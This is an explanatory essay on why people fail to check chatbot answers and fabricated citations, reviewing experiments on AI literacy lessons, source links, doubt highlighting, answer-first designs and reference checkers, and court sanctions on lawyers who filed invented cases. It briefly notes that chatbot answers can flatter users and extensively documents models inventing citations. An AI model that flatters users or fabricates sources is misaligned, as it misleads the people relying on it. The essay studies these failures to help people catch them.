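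Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Co-author Chi B. Vu told the magazine that the warning "wasn't ignored exactly" but was "overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI on certain tasks. The effort of checking may also have played a part. A student can check a summary by comparing it with its source, but to check a difficult calculation she may have to do the work she was using the chatbot to avoid.

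The students who trusted the chatbot's mathematics also had some reason to, and that trust becomes more reasonable every year because language models have become much better at mathematics. A list of weak spots goes out of date, and a reader who finds that one item no longer applies may stop believing the rest.

### A lesson on how chatbots fail

In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues gave 19 high-school students a fuller explanation of specific failures during a summer course in June 2025. The two-and-a-half-hour lesson covered why a model lacks information about events after its training data ends, why its output can include plausible but fake citations, why its answers can flatter users, and how to compare those answers with other sources. Before and after the lesson, students answered questions about current events and found ten links to support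 one side of a debate, using a chatbot or anything else they chose. The researchers combined logs of students' activity in the course software with students' own descriptions of what they had done elsewhere.

Before the lesson, all 19 students agreed that language models can produce inaccurate information. They were much vaguer about how, and their knowledge had little connection with their behavior. Only one student could describe the problem with recent events, and that student didn't check the chatbot's answers about them. Of the 18 who couldn't describe it, 11 checked the chatbot's answers or avoided using it.

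The number of students who accepted a chatbot's answer about current events without verifying it fell from nine before the lesson to one afterwards, but much of this improvement came from students choosing a different tool. Li and colleagues counted a student as careful if she used almost anything other than a chatbot without web access, including an ordinary search or a chatbot that could search the web. Students took 42% of the questions straight to the chatbot provided before the lesson, and only 16% afterwards. Switching tools was sensible, since that chatbot could not know the answers, but it is different from learning to check a chatbot's answers.

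The lesson achieved much less on the citation task, which is closer to what lawyers and researchers do. The number of students who could explain why chatbots invent citations rose from three to 18. The number who submitted at least one link to a nonexistent source fell only from seven to four, because four students stopped doing so and one started. With numbers this small, the change could easily be due to chance. Three of the four who submitted such links after the lesson had just verified their answers about current events, so they knew how to check.

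Li and colleagues suggest effort and feedback as reasons for the difference. Typing a question into a search engine takes no longer than typing it into a chatbot, but opening ten links is tedious. The class also went over the correct answers to the first set of current-events questions, so students found out when the chatbot had given them wrong answers, but nobody told them which of their links were broken. One student who switched to Google afterwards explained, "Last time, LLM lied to me."

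The study had no group that did both sets of tasks without the lesson, so students might have improved just as much after only seeing their wrong answers. The second set also had two current-events questions instead of four.

Older evidence suggests that feedback matters more than explanation. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. A course for lawyers could apply this by having them draft a short brief with a chatbot and then search for every case cited in it. Lawyers who found a fabricated case cited in support of their own argument would probably remember it better than a slide about *Mata v. Avianca*.

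### Do people reject correct answers too?

Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. Reading the text made no significant difference to this rate, but students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations.

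A course can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, keeps the two apart. Count it as a hit when a reader rejects a wrong answer and as a false alarm when she rejects a right one. Her ability to tell them apart is then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

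where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a reader rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. After a course, she rejects 75% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones. Her *d′* is still about 1.1, so all she has gained is suspicion. If she had opened the sources instead, she would have rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, and *d′* would have risen.

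The number of right answers she rejects out of suspicion depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, as in the puzzle experiment, she now rejects an average of 7.5 more wrong answers and 7.5 more right ones. If only 10 are wrong, she rejects 1.5 more wrong answers and 13.5 more right ones. Experiments that include many errors therefore make indiscriminate suspicion look more useful than it would be with a chatbot that is rarely wrong.

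A study of news found a similar shift. A team including Tom Dobber of the University of Amsterdam randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch different videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people more inclined to classify online news as false. However, participants judged news items, not chatbot answers, and a video about disinformation gives viewers an obvious reason to expect it.

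### Training for professionals

Results from high-school students solving puzzles are weak evidence about specialists at work. A course might help experts more than it helped the students, because an expert who rejects a correct answer may know enough to find another correct one, and an expert who decides to check usually knows where to look. The Pakistani trial tested practising physicians, but all of them had taken the 20-hour course, so there were no untrained physicians for comparison.

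Even with students, researchers have more often tested what a course teaches than what people do afterwards. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work on AI literacy for this, since it mostly measured knowledge of AI concepts. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes a course to help people resist AI's distorting influence on their beliefs, values and actions, and describes concrete methods for teaching this as underexplored.

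A law firm could fairly easily run a useful trial by training a random half of its lawyers now and the other half in six months. In the meantime, it would compare how many of the cases they cite each group opens, which the firm's legal database may already record. But if 50% of untrained lawyers open every case they cite and the course raises that to 65%, the firm would need about 170 lawyers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if trained lawyers passed the lesson on to untrained colleagues, because that would shrink the difference between the groups.

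If a course frightened lawyers away from chatbots altogether, fabricated citations would fall, and a firm that counted only errors might mistake this for better checking. Counting how often lawyers open the cases a chatbot cites would avoid this problem.

### How long the effects last

Li and colleagues tested their students right after the lesson, when the students were likely to remember it. The results may not hold for a lawyer who files a brief ten months after taking a course.

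Research on misinformation suggests that the effect of a warning will fade. Trattner reviews studies of corrections, media-literacy training and "inoculation" (warning people about misleading techniques before they meet them). The benefits faded within weeks or months in the studies that measured how long they lasted.

Trattner's theory suggests a reason beyond forgetting, which is that later experience can outweigh the warning. In his model, a person's estimate of an assistant's reliability is

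(*k* × *r* + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

where *r* is the reliability she was told, *k* is the number of answers that this statement counts for in her mind, *n* is the number of answers she has since seen, and *m* is how many of those were right. Suppose a trainer tells a doctor that a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and she gives this as much weight as 20 answers of her own. She then uses the chatbot 60 times and notices no errors. Her estimate of its reliability rises from 90% to (18 + 60) / 80, or 97.5%. The error rate in her mind has fallen to a quarter of what the trainer told her, though she may remember the course perfectly.

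If the trainer was right, about six of the 60 answers were wrong. Had she caught all six, her estimate would have stayed at 90%. Trattner's model assumes that people learn after every answer whether the assistant was right, but a doctor who doesn't check often won't. The warning therefore wears off fastest among the people who need it most. (Trattner tested the model only in simulations, so it is a hypothesis about people, and *k* could be much larger for a warning from a trusted colleague.)

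The effects of some teaching have lasted longer. According to Trattner, people who learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, from school lessons or a podcast, still benefited a year later. One rule in his own theory is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study. Such a rule applies however reliable the reader thinks the source is, so a run of correct answers gives her no reason to drop it. The rule "Open every case before you cite it" has the same advantage over the warning "chatbots make mistakes". But a lawyer who remembers this rule still has to spend time opening the cases, while remembering how to judge a claim about a treatment takes no extra time.

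## Showing sources, marking doubt and making people answer first

Developers and researchers have also tried changing the chatbot instead of its users. They have added links to sources, highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and held back the answer until the user has thought about the question. Other programs look up references automatically so the user doesn't have to.

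### Links to sources

A link makes a source easier to check. The kidney specialist could click on her fourth reference to see whether a paper opened, instead of searching PubMed for it. But a link can also reassure people who never click it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and one said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

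Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for both effects. They recruited 308 US adults online and gave each eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one answer from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

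| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.)

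Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links were better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. When an answer had no explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten.

An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it isn't an independent check, but it can still reveal an error. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at 430 million, but concluded that Brazil had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, when those figures make it roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all,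 in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task without help.

Links without an explanation do best in the table only because Theta was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right more than about 57% of the time, links plus an explanation would produce more correct answers than links alone. Most chatbots easily exceed that on everyday questions.

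The links helped even though people seldom opened them. Participants opened at least one link 25.8% of the time when links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time. Participants were about as likely to open a link when Theta was wrong as when it was right.

Opening a link often failed to help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may exist because careful people click more. The other 63% of the time, people who opened a link agreed with a wrong answer, even though the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

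Links made people more confident in their answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Most people hadn't opened the links, so much of the added confidence can't have come from reading them.

Real chatbots also cite worse sources than Theta did. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that a chatbot's citation rate was a poor guide to its accuracy. It also points to other research in which citations routinely failed to support the claims beside them.

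### How often people open links

Browsing records suggest that people open links even less often outside experiments. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that on US desktop computers, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site. In July 2025, 1.3% of messages led to one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that when Google showed an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

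These figures don't measure how often people skip checks, because many people who use ChatGPT or Google have nothing to check. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, avoided this problem by asking 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even then, the highest click rate, for ChatGPT, was only about 12%.

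The nearest evidence on specialists comes from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from two of its tools. One writes a report on a scientific question, and clicking a citation opens the relevant excerpt from the cited paper. Users opened these excerpts at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first. In the other tool, which lists papers with short summaries, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same period, apparently because the summaries told users enough.

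Experience with a tool can therefore make people check more or less, depending on what it shows them. The 27% is a relative increase, though, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 12.7%, for example. Users also may not have been asking about their own specialty.

People may open more links when someone is watching. Earlier in their research, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues observed 16 people over video calls as they used ChatGPT and thought aloud. The participants opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, more than twice the rate in the online experiment, although the tasks also differed.

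### Highlighting doubtful words

A chatbot that marked its doubtful passages could help the kidney specialist decide which of her five references to look up first. But a language model's uncertainty about which word to use is different from uncertainty about whether a fact is correct.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a common version of highlighting. They coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. In a citation, the word "haemodialysis" with a probability of 50% would be marked pink even if the title is correct, because the model might have written "high-flux" at that point instead. A leading journal's name with a probability of 95% would be left unmarked even if the journal never published the paper.

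The experiment had 400 participants, recruited online. Each answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. On the logic questions, half the advice was right. One group saw the plain advice, another saw it with doubtful words highlighted, and a third saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

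The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people follow wrong advice less often. They seemed to follow right advice less often too, although that drop could be chance (*p* = 0.1). With an accurate chatbot, highlighting would do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot contradicts a user 100 times and is right 90 of those times. At the rates in the table, a user who sees plain advice follows about 59 right answers and six wrong ones. With highlighting, she follows about 47 right answers and four wrong ones, so she avoids two mistakes but loses 12 or 13 right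 answers.

Participants also spent longer on highlighted advice and rated it less accurate and helpful than plain advice. The researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting would lead people to check one.

The disclaimer produced the best balance on the logic questions, whereas general warnings had weak results elsewhere. But this was the only statistically significant result (*p* = 0.04) among the dozen such comparisons Bo and colleagues made, so it could easily be luck. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the balance on the bean-counting task. People also spent about as long on advice with a disclaimer as on plain advice, so there is little sign that it made them work harder.

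### Stating confidence in words and numbers

A chatbot can also state its doubt in words, as in "I'm not sure, but...". In Sunnie Kim's 2024 experiment, such phrases affected how much people trusted and relied on the answers, but didn't prompt them to search more. According to Warren and colleagues, the effect depended heavily on the exact wording.

People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though numbers look more precise. When Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees a percentage, some took it as the chance that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

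In May 2025, the same researchers surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. Their most common methods included searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources, while asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 77% said the same about legal matters. The amount of checking people reported is hard to reconcile with the browsing records, unless those who said they "sometimes" verified answers did so rarely.

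A separate experiment in June 2025 tested how such marks affect people's impressions. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers carried a confidence label or percentage, some showed source icons, some combined the icons with a confident or cautious sentence, and some had no mark. Half of the versions were wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

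Participants rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the marks affected ratings about as little as actual accuracy did. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer detectably affected their trust.

Nobody looking at a screenshot could open a source, so the experiment measured impressions and not checking. Warren and colleagues also attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. The results show how far people can be swayed by a mark that carries no information, and a mark that usually appeared on wrong answers might be worth much more. (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, but the findings hardly advertise the idea.)

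### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Users may have to enter their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or request it before it is shown. This is meant to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen.

In the best-known test, which predates ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people make decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to *AI Watchdog*, their designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But waiting takes time, and participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

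Every participant in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, including those who saw plain advice, so it does not test whether answering first helps. People who had already committed to an answer still followed wrong advice that contradicted it 56% of the time, so answering first does not guarantee that people will reject such advice. The general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions before seeing an AI's assessment also gave up many correct diagnoses.

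Bo and colleagues tested advice that withheld the final answer. On the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without naming it. On the bean-counting task, it gave every step of the calculation except the last, which participants had to do themselves. This reduced the share who moved at all toward bad estimates from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved toward good ones from 91% to 67%. Participants spent nearly twice as long on this advice as others did on plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, and they found it less helpful.

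Answering first should help an expert most when she has an answer to give. If the kidney specialist wrote down a cefazolin dose before opening the chatbot's summary, she would notice a different dose at once. But answering first would not help her catch the fourth reference, because she has no prior opinion on whether that paper exists.

Showing the evidence before the answer might do more to encourage checking. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about food and disease using facts extracted from scientific papers. The team first tested an ordinary layout, with the answer next to tables of evidence, on five graduate students. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for entries that matched it. One of the two food science students skipped verification when the answer was as expected.

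The redesigned system shows a summary of the evidence and hides the answer until the user ticks a box confirming that she has reviewed the evidence. Six food-science researchers, each with at least three years' experience, tried it. One looked through the evidence before ticking the box, as intended. Another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

One of the six researchers doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, and opened the excerpt behind it. The paper described an experiment in which scientists had injected curcumin into blueberries. Expertise and an easy check worked well together here, but the researcher looked only because the claim was improbable. Lee, Lam and colleagues had no comparison group and say their study does not show less overreliance.

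### Automatic reference checkers

A reference checker fully automates one kind of check. It extracts the title, authors and year of each reference, searches databases of scholarly papers, and compares the details. If the kidney specialist ran her summary through one, it should find no match for the fourth reference and flag it. She wouldn't have to do the search herself or suspect a problem first.

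Such a program can confirm that a paper exists and that the reference describes it correctly. If it has the full text, it can also search for a quotation word for word. Confirming that the paper supports the claim is much harder, because the program has to compare meanings and not just words.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a checker for reports on damaged medical devices. It checks that dates and serial numbers match the source exactly, and it measures how similar ordinary sentences are in meaning to the source. In the paper's own evaluation, the checker detected over 83% of fabricated details such as dates and serial numbers, and 72% of fabricated statements. Similarity is an imperfect test of whether the source supports a sentence, because "dialysis removes most cefazolin" and "dialysis removes little cefazolin"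 are very similar but contradict each other.

Independent tests of reference checkers are scarce. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found problems with 33, including nonexistent papers, wrong authors and incorrect identifiers.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
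|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best checkers caught nearly every bad reference but also flagged about half of the sound ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute this partly to errors in reading PDF files and gaps in the databases, and they recommend looking up every flagged reference by hand.

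False alarms would be a bigger share of the flags in ordinary use, because almost a third of the references in the test were bad. Suppose an author runs RefChecker on 30 references, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. At the rates in the table, it would flag 15 or 16 of them, and on average only 0.6 of those would be bad. The author would still save half the work and miss very few errors. But after a dozen false alarms, she may well dismiss the flag that matters. (The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.)

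Developers' own figures need more caution. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its checker flagged 94 of 100 references known to be fabricated. The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. According to *CiteAudit* (2026), most citation checkers are proprietary, and their makers have published neither their methods nor a standard test. Companies that sell checkers have an interest in advertising the fabrications their tools catch and saying less about false alarms. *CiteAudit* also has a conflict of interest, since it presents a rival tool and finds that it outperforms the others.

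The results also depend on what counts as a fabricated reference. *HALLMARK* (2026) scored 20 versions of such checkers and found that their ranking changed with the definition. The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, count a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title exists. The organisers of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, also count references with egregiously wrong details. Flagging a real paper cited with the wrong journal is therefore correct under ICLR's rule but a false alarm under ICML's.

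All five checkers in the independent test search scholarly databases, so they are no use for a lawyer's case citations. These tests also didn't measure how people use the software. An author who sees "verified" beside a reference may open the paper less often, although the program has confirmed only that the paper exists.

### The four changes compared

The figures below come from different people doing different tasks, so the effect sizes are not comparable. The link figures are for answers without explanations, and the highlighting and forcing figures are for the logic questions.

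| Change | Checking | Following wrong answers | Following right answers | Experts tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | People opened a link about a quarter of the time | Fell from 78% to 68% | Rose from 67% to 73%, possibly by chance | No, except for logs of clicks in a research tool |
| Marks of doubt (highlighting) | Not measured | Fell from 56% to 38% | Fell from 66% to 52%, possibly by chance | No |
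| Cognitive forcing (answer withheld) | Not measured | Fell from 56% to 37% | Fell from 66% to 58%, possibly by chance | Six food-science researchers used an evidence-first version, with no comparison group |
| Automatic reference checkers | Software caught 18 to 32 of 33 bad references | Not measured | Not measured, but software flagged 20 to 53 of 71 sound references | No, tested on documents |

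## Shared work, penalties and required checks

Links, highlights and reference checkers help the person who reads the chatbot's answer. But many professional documents pass through several people, and the one who signs may never see the chatbot. Each extra reader could open a source, but the others can also assume that this reader has already done so.

### How a check disappears between two people

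Suppose a lawyer who works alone looks up the citations in 80% of her briefs. She then hires an assistant to write first drafts. The assistant expects her to review everything before it goes out, so he looks up the citations in only 40% of them. She assumes that he found the cases in a legal database, so she also looks them up in only 40%. If they decide independently, at least one of them checks 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the briefs, which is less than the 80% she checked alone. If they always skip the same briefs, because both are busy in the same weeks, the figure falls to 40%.

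This can happen even if neither the lawyer nor her assistant is lazy. "Reviewing" a draft can mean reading its argument or opening every case it cites, and the assistant may expect her to open the cases when she only reads the argument. Delegation also changes which mistakes she looks for. Assistants misread cases but rarely invent them, so if she doesn't know that he used a chatbot, she has little reason to check whether a case exists.

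For a September 2025 article, 404 Media studied how lawyers explain such failures to judges. Its reporters started with Charlotin's database, which then listed more than 410 cases, and obtained court records from dozens of American cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers, but few replied. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. They also blamed illness, malware, bereavement and their own carelessness.

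In at least six of the cases quoted, somebody else had written the draft. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals was handling one for free and paid a freelance paralegal to help. He read, finalised and filed her draft without looking at the authorities it cited. A New York lawyer reviewed a clerk's draft but did not check the citations. An Arizona lawyer said of the brief's writer, "we relied on her professionalism and prior performance".

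The article quotes explanations but does not count them, and an assistant is a convenient person to blame. The excuse is a weak defence, though, because a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations whoever wrote it. Blaming the assistant therefore means admitting to signing without checking, which makes that admission more believable than the claim that the assistant caused the problem.

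### Two firms, one outline

Lawyers at large firms also lose track of who has checked what. In a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, a lawyer named Copeland used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who used it in a brief. The US District Court for the Central District of California wrote in a 2025 order that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know that Copeland had used AI and didn't ask.

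Nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two referred to cases that don't exist, according to *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Michael Wilner, the retired magistrate judge overseeing the dispute, could not confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers about them. K&L Gates sent back a new version the same day, without those two citations but with the other AI-generated errors still in it.

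That second failure is harder to excuse than the first. Two bad citations out of 27 should have made the lawyers suspect the other 25, but they treated the email as a list of corrections. Brinsa describes a similar repair in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee learned that his quotations did not exist, so he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

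Wilner called the State Farm brief a "collective debacle" and sanctioned no individual lawyer, the ABA Journal reported. The two firms together had to pay $31,100. *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys’ AI Briefing Errors* (Mealey's, 2025) breaks this down into $26,100 for Wilner's fees and $5,000 for the defence's costs.

Two safeguards failed at the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a motion containing fabricated citations. In a letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm said that the people preparing the motion had not followed its AI policy, and that its separate review of legal citations had missed the errors. The opposing firm found them. The list of errors ran to three pages, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law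 firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, so a reviewer who opened a handful of the sources would probably have found something.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

No opposing lawyer checks a consulting report for mistakes. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a review by Deloitte of the system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found references in the review to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

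Rudge told the Associated Press that one of the false references credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Jeff Hancock's critics had argued that an unfamiliar title should alarm an expert. This one alarmed Rudge, but it helped that he knew the supposed author.

In October, Deloitte supplied a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. At least two organisations had handled the report before publication. Deloitte's staff could expect the client to read it closely, and the client could expect a firm charging that much to have checked its references. The public accounts don't show whether either side reasoned this way.

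### Fines, fee awards and referrals

Courts have responded to false citations mainly with penalties, which have grown. In April 2025, a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, Ochsner reported. That December, a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being candid or apologetic enough. The same month, a Mississippi lawyer was ordered to pay more than $20,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). A Kansas judge fined four lawyers who had signed documents with false citations a total of $12,000, according to Mealey's' *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

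The largest sums usually include the other side's legal fees. Ochsner describes an Illinois law firm and one of its partners who had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* reports that an Oregon lawyer was ordered in early 2026 to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

Some judges have imposed more than financial penalties. A federal judge in Alabama imposed about $55,000 in sanctions on the lawyer Franklin Eaton, referred him to the state bar and recommended that it find him incompetent to practise, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026). Another judge barred a lawyer from the whole district after finding that he had destroyed evidence of his AI use, according to Law360's *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’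 By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026).

Whether a bigger fine makes checking worthwhile depends on how often the lawyer thinks courts catch fabrications. The lawyer who believed that only 0.2% of citations are fabricated would spend 30 seconds looking one up if she expected a fabrication to cost her more than about $1,316. If she thinks courts catch 1% of fabrications, a $5,000 fine costs her an average of $50 per fabrication, and even a $109,700 fine costs her $1,097, which is still too little to make her check. If she thinks courts catch 30%, the $5,000 fine is enough, because it costs her $1,500 on average.

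In the arithmetic, a likelier fine and a larger one are interchangeable, but people may not respond to them the same way. In a 2013 review of crime research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Fee awards may therefore matter most because they give opponents a reason to look for false citations. Judges can strengthen that reason by refusing fees to opponents who miss them. The California appeals court that imposed a $10,000 fine in September 2025 refused to award fees, the ABA Journal reported, because the other side seemed to have learned of the fabrications only from the court.

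### The Alabama apology

The case of the Alabama lawyer who apologised for false citations and then cited more is an obvious argument against relying on penalties. According to the court's opinion in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* (McCool, 2026), W. Perry Hall represented two grandchildren in a family dispute over trusts. His opponent's brief listed quotations he had used that did not appear in the cited cases, and several cases he had cited that did not seem to exist. Hall responded in one footnote of his reply, where he admitted misquoting two law articles and blamed an AI research tool.

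One of the false cases Hall cited straight after the apology was *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association*. His opponent had already told him, in the brief he was replying to, that this case could not be found, so he didn't need to search a database to discover the problem. One justice found it hard to imagine that Hall would still cite it unless he had used AI to write the apology.

The court ordered Hall to pay $17,200 in fees and double the costs of the appeal, referred him to the state bar, and prohibited him from filing anything else there without a second lawyer's signature. It also dismissed his clients' appeal. Justice Sellers objected to the dismissal because the clients could hardly have agreed to the false citations. Sellers would have decided the appeal on its merits and ruled against them.

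Hall's case shows that embarrassment and a specific warning may not be enough to deter someone. When he wrote the second brief, an opponent had caught him over the first but no court had yet punished him for it, so his case doesn't show that fines fail to deter.

### Sparing the last person to sign

An out-of-town lawyer often needs a colleague admitted to the court, known as local counsel, to file documents. This arrangement encourages the double assumption described above. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a Florida federal case, the local counsel signed and filed a visiting lawyer's response without checking its one fabricated citation.

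A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with fabricated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

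The ruling rewards candour, and a fine might have seemed harsh for a man who had little time to act. But local counsel is often the last person who can stop a false citation, and he is least likely to check a brief that arrives late. If lateness becomes a reliable excuse, nobody involved has much reason to send drafts earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania judge chose different penalties for two lawyers who had both signed filings with false citations, ordering one to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of fellow lawyers.

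### What the number of cases can't show

Michigan Public suggests that the sanctions of 2025 didn't have much effect as a warning, since cases kept increasing. But sanctions could have reduced carelessness even as cases rose, because more lawyers were using AI and opponents and judges had learned to look for false citations. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a federal judge, Choe-Groves (2026), described the use of AI in law as growing exponentially.

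The number of fabrications that courts detect can rise even as lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs drafted with AI in one year. Five percent contain a fabrication that nobody on the lawyer's side caught, and courts detect a fifth of these, or 100 cases. After a wave of fines, the share of bad briefs halves to 2.5%. But lawyers now file 50,000 AI-drafted briefs, and courts detect two-fifths of the bad ones, or 500 cases, five times as many as before.

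The quarterly fall during 2026 is no better evidence that sanctions work, because chatbots also improved. A court could test this more directly by looking up every citation in a few hundred randomly chosen filings each quarter. That would show what share of filings had false citations, including those no opponent had noticed, and whether that share fell after the court announced a new penalty.

### Rewards and immediate feedback

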